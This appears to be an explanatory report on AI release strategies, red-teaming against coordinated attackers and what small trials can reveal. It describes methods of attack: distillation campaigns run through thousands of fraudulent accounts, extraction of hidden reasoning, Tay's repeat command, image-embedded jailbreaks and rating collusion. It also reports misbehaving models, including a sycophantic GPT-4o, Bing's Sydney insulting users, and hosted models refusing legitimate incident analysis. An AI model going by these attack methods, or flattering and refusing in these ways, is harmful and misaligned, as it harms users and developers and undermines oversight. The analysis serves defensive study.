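| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models tune them to tests they can see. Epoch gives this as one reason its general estimate may be too low. It also notes that the leading closed companies don't always release their best models, which matters here because the delay that withholding can create starts when a model exists, not when the public gets it. AISI added that it could not predict from its result how soon open models would match the large jump in hacking ability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

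So a company that withholds a leading model probably gains something like half a year.

### What half a year is worth

Anthropic tried to use such a delay in April 2026. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the company gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, instead of releasing it to the public. These organisations were to find and fix flaws in important software under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted by Willison (2026), was that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

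*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared thirteen large American organisations that had early access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The American organisations more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month each, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

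The last figure overstates the benefit, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, and disclosures then rise to 2,500 while attackers still exploit 14, the share falls from 1.4% to under 0.6%. The study does show that early access helped firms repair many flaws that nobody had yet exploited, and it found no sign that disclosing them helped attackers. The main benefit would come later, if attackers with similar models looked for those flaws and found them already fixed. Mosk also observed only when vendors issued fixes, not when users installed them, and attackers can exploit the delay between the two. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

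Whether a delay is worth having depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this. Each group that lacks access finds a substitute at some rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Publishing the weights today raises a group's chance of having the capability t years from now by

e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates of gaining access to a model without publication (λ) are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or pay for a foreign one, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At one year, publication adds 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of having access and 50 to the defenders', which favours publication. But it adds almost 100 points for amateur attackers who have no other route, and whose λ is therefore close to zero. The decision then depends on how much damage amateurs could do and how much of it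 people could repair. Commey finds that each of the four policies studied, from controlled access to publication with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions, and does not conclude that release is generally better.

The same model shows when it helps to give defenders the system first. They have to put their protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

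μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so that μ is 4. A head start of six months then succeeds 74% of the time, and one of two weeks succeeds 14% of the time.

In August 2026, Z.ai chose to delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and tested and strengthened its safeguards, but it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A short delay can be worthwhile, but two weeks was probably too little time for most defenders to do much.

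### The people left out

The third argument is that restricting access does harm of its own. Project Glasswing's launch partners were all based in the United States, and most were very large companies. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese and Russian firms, although people in many countries use products from companies such as Huawei and Lenovo. Independent researchers who are paid for each valid flaw they report in other companies' software also had no access.

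Mosk found that these researchers kept looking for flaws but shifted to other software. Those who had previously worked only on the favoured organisations' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. This may even have helped the public, since Mythos Preview had not searched those products. The more serious harm was probably to the excluded firms and their customers.

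Small organisations have a similar complaint. The Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, supports the volunteers and companies that maintain much of the world's freely available software. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, it wrote that advanced security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and called for evenly distributed access.

A developer can meet much of this objection without a public launch. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI went further with trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the general public. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individual defenders whose identities it had verified, and to hundreds of teams responsible for critical software.

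The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 is a harder case. The platform's staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models from leading companies, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. They used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen passwords outside the company.

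Vetted access arranged in advance could have prevented the refusals, but it would still have required sending sensitive data to an outside company. Published weights avoid this, which is a real advantage. Still, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Attackers can also download GLM-5.2, and they may make better use of it. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* observed that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

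Restricting access also lets a developer choose who can evaluate its system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* describes developers that kept their image generators closed and published only selected pictures, such as ones showing only animals or human silhouettes. Outsiders couldn't use these pictures to judge how the systems portrayed people. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* raises the same problem about Mythos Preview. If only a few organisations can run a model, outsiders can't easily check how many of the flaws it reports are false alarms, or how much human work it takes to verify them.

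Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was not the only judge of its abilities. More researchers could have tested it through a hosted service. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 that way without disclosing the sizes of the versions it sold, outsiders worked out the sizes by running standard tests. Wider access alone would still leave researchers afraid of losing it. A neutral staged release board would address that problem.

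### Between open and closed

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six options for releasing a system, from fully closed to fully open. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier but control harder. Only the developer can use a fully closed system. The next option is staged release. Hosted access lets people use a system through a simple interface, such as a web page, while API access lets their own programs send it requests. Users can run a downloadable model on their own computers, and a fully open one comes with everything else, including the training data.

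Solaiman treats who may use a system as partly separate from these levels, because a developer can restrict either a hosted service or a download to approved people. Staged release is really a schedule, which a company can follow at several of the other levels, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's downloads and GPT-3's hosted service.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes letting only credentialed researchers download powerful models with clear scientific uses, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access. Independent researchers could then examine a model's internals without everyone getting a copy. But Solaiman had already pointed out that researchers share things with colleagues, and the developer can't see them do it. Although restricting downloads slows a model's spread, one careless or idealistic recipient can defeat the restriction by leaking the model.

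Release status is also a poor guide to how many people can use a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, which it examines by the resources a system requires, how usable it is and how useful it is. Cost alone can greatly affect access. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although Opus generally got further.

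ChatGPT shows how much usability matters. When OpenAI released it in November 2022, programmers could already use the company's hosted language models. ChatGPT, built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, let anyone who could type a question use one for free.

A developer can also offer different levels of access to the same technology at the same time. Mosk notes that by 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both restricting high-risk hacking uses in their public models and offering less restricted versions to vetted security professionals. Under this approach, most people get a widely tested general assistant on the first day, and the only debate is over who should wait for the high-risk capabilities.

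## Whether red teams should imitate coordinated attackers: the arguments

Before a developer releases a system, whether to a thousand people or to everyone, it has to decide what kinds of attacker to test it against. Red teams usually imitate one person acting alone. The argument for imitating groups as well is that many real attackers work together. Against this, it can be argued that simulating a group is an expensive way to find faults that one competent tester would have found alone. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what a group can do that a single tester can't.

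### What a group can add

Coordination can help attackers find weaknesses, because they can tell one another what works. Suppose a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse) takes 200 hours to find and is worth ten hours' work to anyone who wants to use it. Nobody would look for it alone, but a hundred people who divided the search and shared the result would spend only two hours each.

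Coordinated attackers can also use the same fault from many accounts at once, which increases the harm and gives staff less time to react. If 10,000 customers each talk a shop's chatbot into a $50 discount overnight, the shop loses $500,000 before anyone comes in to work.

Finally, a group can have a joint effect, meaning a result that no single account could produce. For example, if a chatbot adds a fact to its shared memory once five users have proposed it, five liars can change the answer for everybody, but one can't. Attackers would also have a joint effect if they outvoted the honest people rating a chatbot's replies. One person with five accounts can do the same thing as five people.

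Tay's attackers benefited from discovery and repetition, since they shared the "repeat after me" command and then used it in large numbers, though a single tester could have found it. Whether they also had a joint effect depends on whether Tay learned from them, which is unsettled.

But finding a fault is easier than judging how serious it is. A tester who reported that Tay would repeat any sentence might have been told that the feature was working as intended. The feature was dangerous because a crowd could use it to publish insults faster than Microsoft's staff could read them. A simulated crowd would have made this obvious, but so would a quick calculation of the two rates.

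### Recent campaigns

Some of the largest known campaigns against AI models are attempts to copy them. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

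*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much larger campaign seven months later. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every hundred seconds per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

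This was mainly repetition, which let Alibaba collect more and keep going despite bans. If a developer limits how much each account can do, repetition on this scale is also close to a joint effect, because no single account could collect so much.

Another company sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that succeeded. A small red team could easily miss such techniques. If one in a thousand works, a tester who tries 500 has only about a 39% chance of finding at least one, while 12,000 attempts would find about a dozen.

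Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on selling them chips, so it has reasons to describe the threat in strong terms. Outsiders also can't check which company was behind which accounts. But Anthropic could count the traffic on its own service, and it notes that OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns.

Anthropic also found a network of more than twenty fake dating apps that used Claude to play most of the people. About three-quarters of the profiles offered to users in the United States were AI personas, and users paid to keep talking. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the payments, so a red team that examined one conversation at a time would probably have approved each one.

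Influence operations are also coordinated, but much of the coordination happens outside the AI model. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports pointed to at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms. According to the reports, staff in one operation provoked a critic named Hui Bo into arguing on X, then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. X restricted the account, though OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. If the claim is true, the complaints had a joint effect, much like outvoting honest raters, but on X's system rather than OpenAI's model.

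OpenAI banned only one ChatGPT account in that case. In another, a user linked to the Russian network Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. OpenAI could see only one person asking for seven short texts, so even a red team of a hundred colluding ChatGPT users would not have exposed the operation.

Other operations do use several accounts on the AI service itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. But accounts that only divide up the writing don't exploit any weakness that depends on how many of them there are. The distillation campaigns are better evidence for simulating groups, because those attackers used many accounts against the AI company's own defences.

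### What red teams usually test

Red teams began by imitating organised enemies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, American planners used red for the Soviet Union.

AI red teams more often imitate individuals. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Microsoft's red team uses to plan its work. The framework allows the team to imitate a "person or persons", but the team plays a single user in all five published case studies.

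Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. They want red teams to question a project at every stage, from the first idea to the system's retirement. During design, for example, a red team should ask how people might game the system. Once the system is in use, the team should check whether the system's alarms work, since staff who receive too many false alarms may overlook a real attack.

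This supports testing how users affect one another, which a lone tester typing prompts can't do. It less clearly supports simulating coordinated attacks. Majumdar and colleagues do not ask red teams to pose as colluding people, and a developer could study many of these interactions with honest volunteers. Still, if one user's behaviour can change what another user gets, it would be odd to test only with well-meaning users.

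### How banks run such tests

Banking supervisors already require tests modelled on real attackers. The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such tests, normally every three years, of financial firms that the authorities select.

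To begin a test, the bank and its supervisor agree on which services matter most, such as sending payments. Threat intelligence specialists then study which criminal or state-backed groups are likely to attack that bank and how those groups work, and write scenarios based on them. Testers act out the scenarios against the bank's live systems, for at least twelve weeks under TIBER-EU. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real attack. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review what happened, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

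For example, the testers might imitate a gang that steals through a bank's payment system. They trick an employee into giving up a password, spend several weeks moving from one computer to another, and try to reach the software that sends money. If they succeed, the bank has found a route it needs to close. It also learns whether anybody noticed them.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because these tests imitate organised groups rather than crowds. A gang needs one way into a bank, and a few skilled people can imitate the gang. A red team imitating Alibaba's campaign would need thousands of accounts, though not thousands of people to run them.

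Live testing is also riskier for a chatbot that learns, because a red team that fed it false ratings would poison it for real users. The team could attack a private copy instead, but the staff who monitor the public service wouldn't see the attack unless the company connected their tools to the copy. Majumdar and colleagues themselves warn that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, partly because AI systems behave less predictably.

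The most useful practice for AI developers to borrow is testing the defenders by surprise. An attack by thousands of accounts may exploit no new fault in the model, so its success depends largely on how quickly someone notices that the accounts are connected.

### Simple faults first

Microsoft's red team provides the best evidence for starting with single testers. By October 2024, the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that basic techniques often work as well as methods that need heavy computing and full access to the model, and sometimes work better. In one operation, a model usually refused a request for illegal content when the tester typed it but often complied when the tester put the instructions in a picture, a weakness that one person can find alone.

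A developer whose product still fails simple tests would waste money by simulating a coordinated attack. Fixing a simple fault also prevents a crowd from exploiting it. If Microsoft had removed Tay's repeat command, 4chan users would have had to find another weakness to exploit.

This is a good argument for doing the simple tests first, but a developer can still test for coordination afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that handmade jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the machine-generated ones researchers have studied closely, which supports testing for coordination. This sharing is a form of discovery, and it affects how a developer should interpret its own test results.

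Microsoft's team sees its goal as making attacks take more effort than they are worth to the attacker. Sharing work and results reduces the effort each attacker needs. If a jailbreak takes 200 hours to find, the system is well protected against people working alone, but not against a hundred people who share the work, or against anyone who reads about the jailbreak the next day. A developer that measures only how long one tester takes to break its system will overestimate how safe the system is.

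The developer can correct for this without simulating a crowd, by assuming that everybody will soon know whatever one tester finds. It can often estimate the effect of repetition too, by multiplying the harm from one use by the number of likely users. Joint effects are much harder to estimate without a test, because they depend on how the system combines input from different accounts. They are therefore a better reason to run a group test than discovery or repetition.

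### Too many possible attacks

A red team planning a group attack has to choose how many attackers there are, what they want, how they communicate and how patient they are. Ten options for each would give 10,000 combinations, not counting the choice of which fault to exploit. Testing a few of them might show very little about the rest.

Security teams have the same problem with ordinary software, and they deal with it by setting priorities. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that these teams profile particular attackers' goals, resources and usual methods, then test for what those attackers would probably do. The researchers found that AI red teams seldom do this. In a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none reported a planning stage before the attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends basing profiles on threat intelligence and the developer's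 own records, and updating them often.

Published accounts of real campaigns now make coordinated attackers easier to imitate. A company that sells access to a model could imitate one scenario from Alibaba's campaign, in which thousands of accounts send similar requests and a second pool of accounts takes over when the company bans the first. It could then test whether its staff would connect the two pools.

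The system's design rules out many other scenarios. If a model's parameters stay fixed and its users share no memory, colluding users have no direct way to change what it tells other people. Its developer can then concentrate on whether a group could evade monitoring or usage limits. For a chatbot that learns from ratings, the developer should add tests in which some raters collude.

Profiles are limited because they describe only attackers whom somebody has already noticed. Sinha and colleagues leave room for more speculative scenarios, especially in research, but a company with a limited budget will probably choose the attackers it knows about. That is reasonable as long as the company doesn't treat success against known attackers as proof of safety against new ones.

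### Catching real attackers instead

A developer might do better to spend the money on catching real attackers after launch. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The requests in such campaigns looked harmless individually, but the pattern was detectable because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. A red team could hardly have guessed all these details in advance.

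Platforms can defeat a large operation by removing its accounts quickly, even if nobody predicted the operation. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI described also ran a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The operators reported that social media platforms took down almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

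Answering some questions also requires observing real use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which finds failures that could happen in the real world, from field testing, which shows how often they happen in regular use. A simulated attack can show that fifty accounts could mislead a chatbot, but not how many people will try to do this.

However, catching attackers after launch means some get through first. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came after that. The figure may be so high partly because Anthropic had become better at spotting such traffic, but banning an account doesn't retrieve the answers already copied through it.

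Simulation and detection are also less separate than the objection implies, because a red team can test a detection system. If the team quietly runs 500 linked accounts on a test service, the company can measure how many exchanges pass before its staff notice, how many of the accounts they find, and how many honest customers they block by mistake. The company can get this evidence only by staging the attack itself. In a real attack, it would learn the first number late and could not measure the second reliably, because nobody outside the attacking group knows how many accounts the group had.

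### Reassurance without information

A staged exercise can also reassure people without revealing much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first versions of Claude. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that look protective but do little. Testers found problems in all six exercises, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the fixes had worked.

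The time available to testers varied greatly. Two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release, while members of the public and hired crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so having many testers doesn't guarantee that they will test for a wide range of harms.

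Simulated group attacks are especially open to this criticism. Suppose ten employees with one account each spend an afternoon simulating a coordinated attack and find nothing. The company could announce that its system had withstood a coordinated attack, although the exercise was almost nothing like a months-long attack using 3,500 accounts. The ten might even learn less than if they had worked separately. If one of them finds a trick in the first hour and shares it, as real attackers would, the other nine may spend the rest of the afternoon repeating it.

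But most of these are faults of badly designed exercises, and Feffer and colleagues proposed better exercises instead of giving up on red-teaming. In every case they studied, red-teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They listed questions for organisers to answer, including how they will judge success and whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary".

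Simulating a group attack requires deciding beforehand how many accounts the attackers control, how long they have, and what result would count as a failure. If a company publishes those figures with its findings, outsiders can compare the exercise with real campaigns and see whether it was small, such as ten accounts used for an afternoon.

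## What a small trial can and cannot reveal

A closed beta, like a simulated attack, can be too small to reveal much. People who favour starting small and people who favour wide release disagree about how much a developer can learn from a thousand users. Part of the answer is arithmetic, and the rest depends on what the developer measures and whether anybody reads the results. Both differed greatly across four trials at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

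### When nothing goes wrong

A system can complete a trial without failing and still have a failure rate above zero, because a rare failure may not occur during the trial. By the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule comes from a short calculation. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

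(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in the trial would be less than one in twenty.

Suppose 1,000 testers each have 20 conversations with a chatbot and nothing goes wrong. With 20,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 per 10,000. If the public then has 10 million conversations a day, the trial result is still consistent with 1,500 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which is three days of public traffic.

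The 1,500 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are. The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is higher because they have fewer conversations. If 50 of the thousand testers are teenagers, they contribute only 1,000 conversations, and the upper limit for teenagers is 3 failures per 1,000.

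Even these bounds are too low, because one tester's conversations aren't independent. The same person brings the same language, job and habits to all twenty, so if the chatbot handles the first one well, it will probably handle the others well too. A standard rough correction divides the number of conversations by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of conversations per tester and ρ measures how alike one tester's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than those of two strangers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 20,000 conversations are worth about 6,900 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 1,500 to about 4,350 failures a day. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 1,000, and the ceiling is 30,000. Nobody knows ρ for a fault that hasn't appeared yet, so a developer that wants more evidence should recruit more testers rather than ask the same ones to keep talking.

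The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any study that found no harm to ask how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. If a chatbot's reviewers spot only half of its failures, the ceiling on its failure rate doubles.

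### Hostile users are rare, and groups of them rarer

A small trial is much worse at revealing coordinated attacks. Suppose one user in a thousand is hostile. A random group of 1,000 testers then includes one hostile person on average, and the chance that it includes exactly k of them is about

e⁻¹/k!

If one user in a thousand is an attacker, a trial with a thousand randomly chosen users has a 37% chance of including no attackers, a 37% chance of including exactly one, and about a 1 in 10 million chance of including ten. At the same rate, a launch that attracts a million users brings in about a thousand attackers.

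Vetting lowers the odds further. The first row of the table assumes that it keeps out nine of every ten hostile applicants.

| Users admitted | Hostile users on average | Chance of at least two | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, vetted | 0.1 | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 1,000, at random | 1 | 26% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000, at random | 10 | Over 99.9% | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Certain | Certain |

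Ten hostile strangers are not a coordinated group, however. Real groups usually form elsewhere and arrive together. Suppose 10 million people want to try a chatbot, and 500 of them belong to a forum whose members would enjoy ruining it. A trial that admits 10,000 people at random would include, on average, 0.5 members of that forum. Once the chatbot opens to everyone, all 500 can sign up and start attacking it, much as 4chan's users could with Tay.

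There are two ways a small closed beta might admit accounts that could coordinate an attack. People on a waiting list aren't a random sample, so if all the members of a forum apply early, several may get in. One person may also obtain several accounts, which is a good reason to check applicants' identities. Otherwise, a closed beta without incidents is almost no evidence about coordinated attacks, and a developer that wants such evidence has to invite attackers on purpose.

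### Forecasting from a small test

A developer can learn more from a test without failures by finding out how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for doing this, motivated by the gap between a beta test and a public launch.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the share of dangerous answers the question's elicitation probability, p. They measure p for each question in a small test, take the ten highest values and convert each into a score:

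ψ = −ln(−ln p)

In theory, and roughly in practice, the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst question's score in a much larger set.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries. The tenfold increase in questions has cut −ln p by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line is straight, every further tenfold increase cuts it by another third. The worst of 10,000 questions should then get a dangerous answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can predict the problem even if none of its testers has received a dangerous answer.

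Jones and colleagues tried this on four versions of Claude with questions about making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 questions for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the questions instead of the worst ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

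But the typical error was a factor of about 50. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The method also relies on the strong assumptions that later questions resemble earlier ones and that attackers don't change their approach after seeing how the model responds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both. They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many questions as they started with. For the trial of 20,000 conversations, that would cover 20 million, or two days of public use. They expect the line to continue beyond that, but checking would have been too expensive.

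The first assumption, that the public will send a similar mix of messages to the testers, fails in a coordinated attack. Once 4chan's users knew that Tay would repeat anything, many of them typed the same command, and the messages Tay received no longer resembled those from Microsoft's recruited testers. A forecast based on the testers' messages would not have applied to these users.

Later work has made rare failures easier to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also showed that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if asked again. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer to each. When they asked it each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

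Angell and colleagues avoided asking 10,000 times by altering each model so that harmful answers became common, then correcting for the change. If an answer is a hundred times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a hundredth of an answer. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who tries one phrasing learns little about how the model would respond to another.

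### Replaying old conversations

A company that already has many users can also test a new model on their past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool.

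When the rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replay had predicted the right direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the replay was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases of a fault per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues attribute this mostly to the difficulty of recreating the tools the model could use in real conversations.

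For entirely new kinds of misbehaviour, they set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure. At 10 million conversations a day, that rate would allow 300 failures.

Replaying old conversations is clearly better than a closed beta for counting known faults, since it covers far more conversations and exposes nobody to the new model. A developer needs live testers mainly to see how people react to the new model, try its new abilities and tell their friends about tricks, none of which replay can show.

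### Bing Chat and the missing complaints

Microsoft prepared its Bing chatbot more carefully than it had prepared Tay. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) says that experts began attacking the underlying model, GPT-4, in the late summer of 2022, and later did several rounds of red-teaming on the chatbot itself. Microsoft also had a program play the user in simulated conversations and used GPT-4 to look for harmful content in them, after checking GPT-4's judgements against those of people. In February 2023, the company opened a limited preview, with a waiting list, to learn how people might misuse the chatbot before a broader release.

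The preview quickly produced some alarming conversations. GeekWire reported that *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had one so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that people in 169 countries had taken part and that 71% had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. It also found that in chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or respond in a tone its designers hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

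Microsoft told testers that most of them wouldn't encounter the problem, but it soon limited them to five exchanges per chat and fifty exchanges per day. According to the company's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

At one in a hundred, conversations that long are common enough to turn up in a small trial. A random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one, and 20,000 would include about 200. To find the fault, Microsoft therefore needed testers who could talk for as long as they liked and staff to read the conversations, but not people in 169 countries.

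Microsoft had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney in India since late 2020, based on earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a user posted on the company's support forum that Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies in the post were real, but noted that they resembled those from the preview. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another user on the forum who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative asked whether this was about Bing.

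Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft's zero was therefore the number of complaints that had reached the right people, and applying the rule of three to it would not give a failure rate.

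The preview let Microsoft change the chatbot within weeks, while the company could still limit who used it. But some of the testers were journalists, so restricting access did little to reduce Microsoft's embarrassment.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

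OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company tested a new version of its model before launch. Automated evaluations generally went well, as did a small A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a few users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

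A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped. Many people like a chatbot that agrees with them, so with more users OpenAI would only have measured their approval more precisely. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI believes helped make the model too agreeable. The trial therefore tested the model partly against the same kind of rating used to train it. Honest users can distort these ratings by accident, and others could manipulate them deliberately.

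Unlike the rare faults that the rule of three describes, this one was common but hard to recognise. A few people who knew how the model was supposed to behave sensed a problem that the A/B test had missed.

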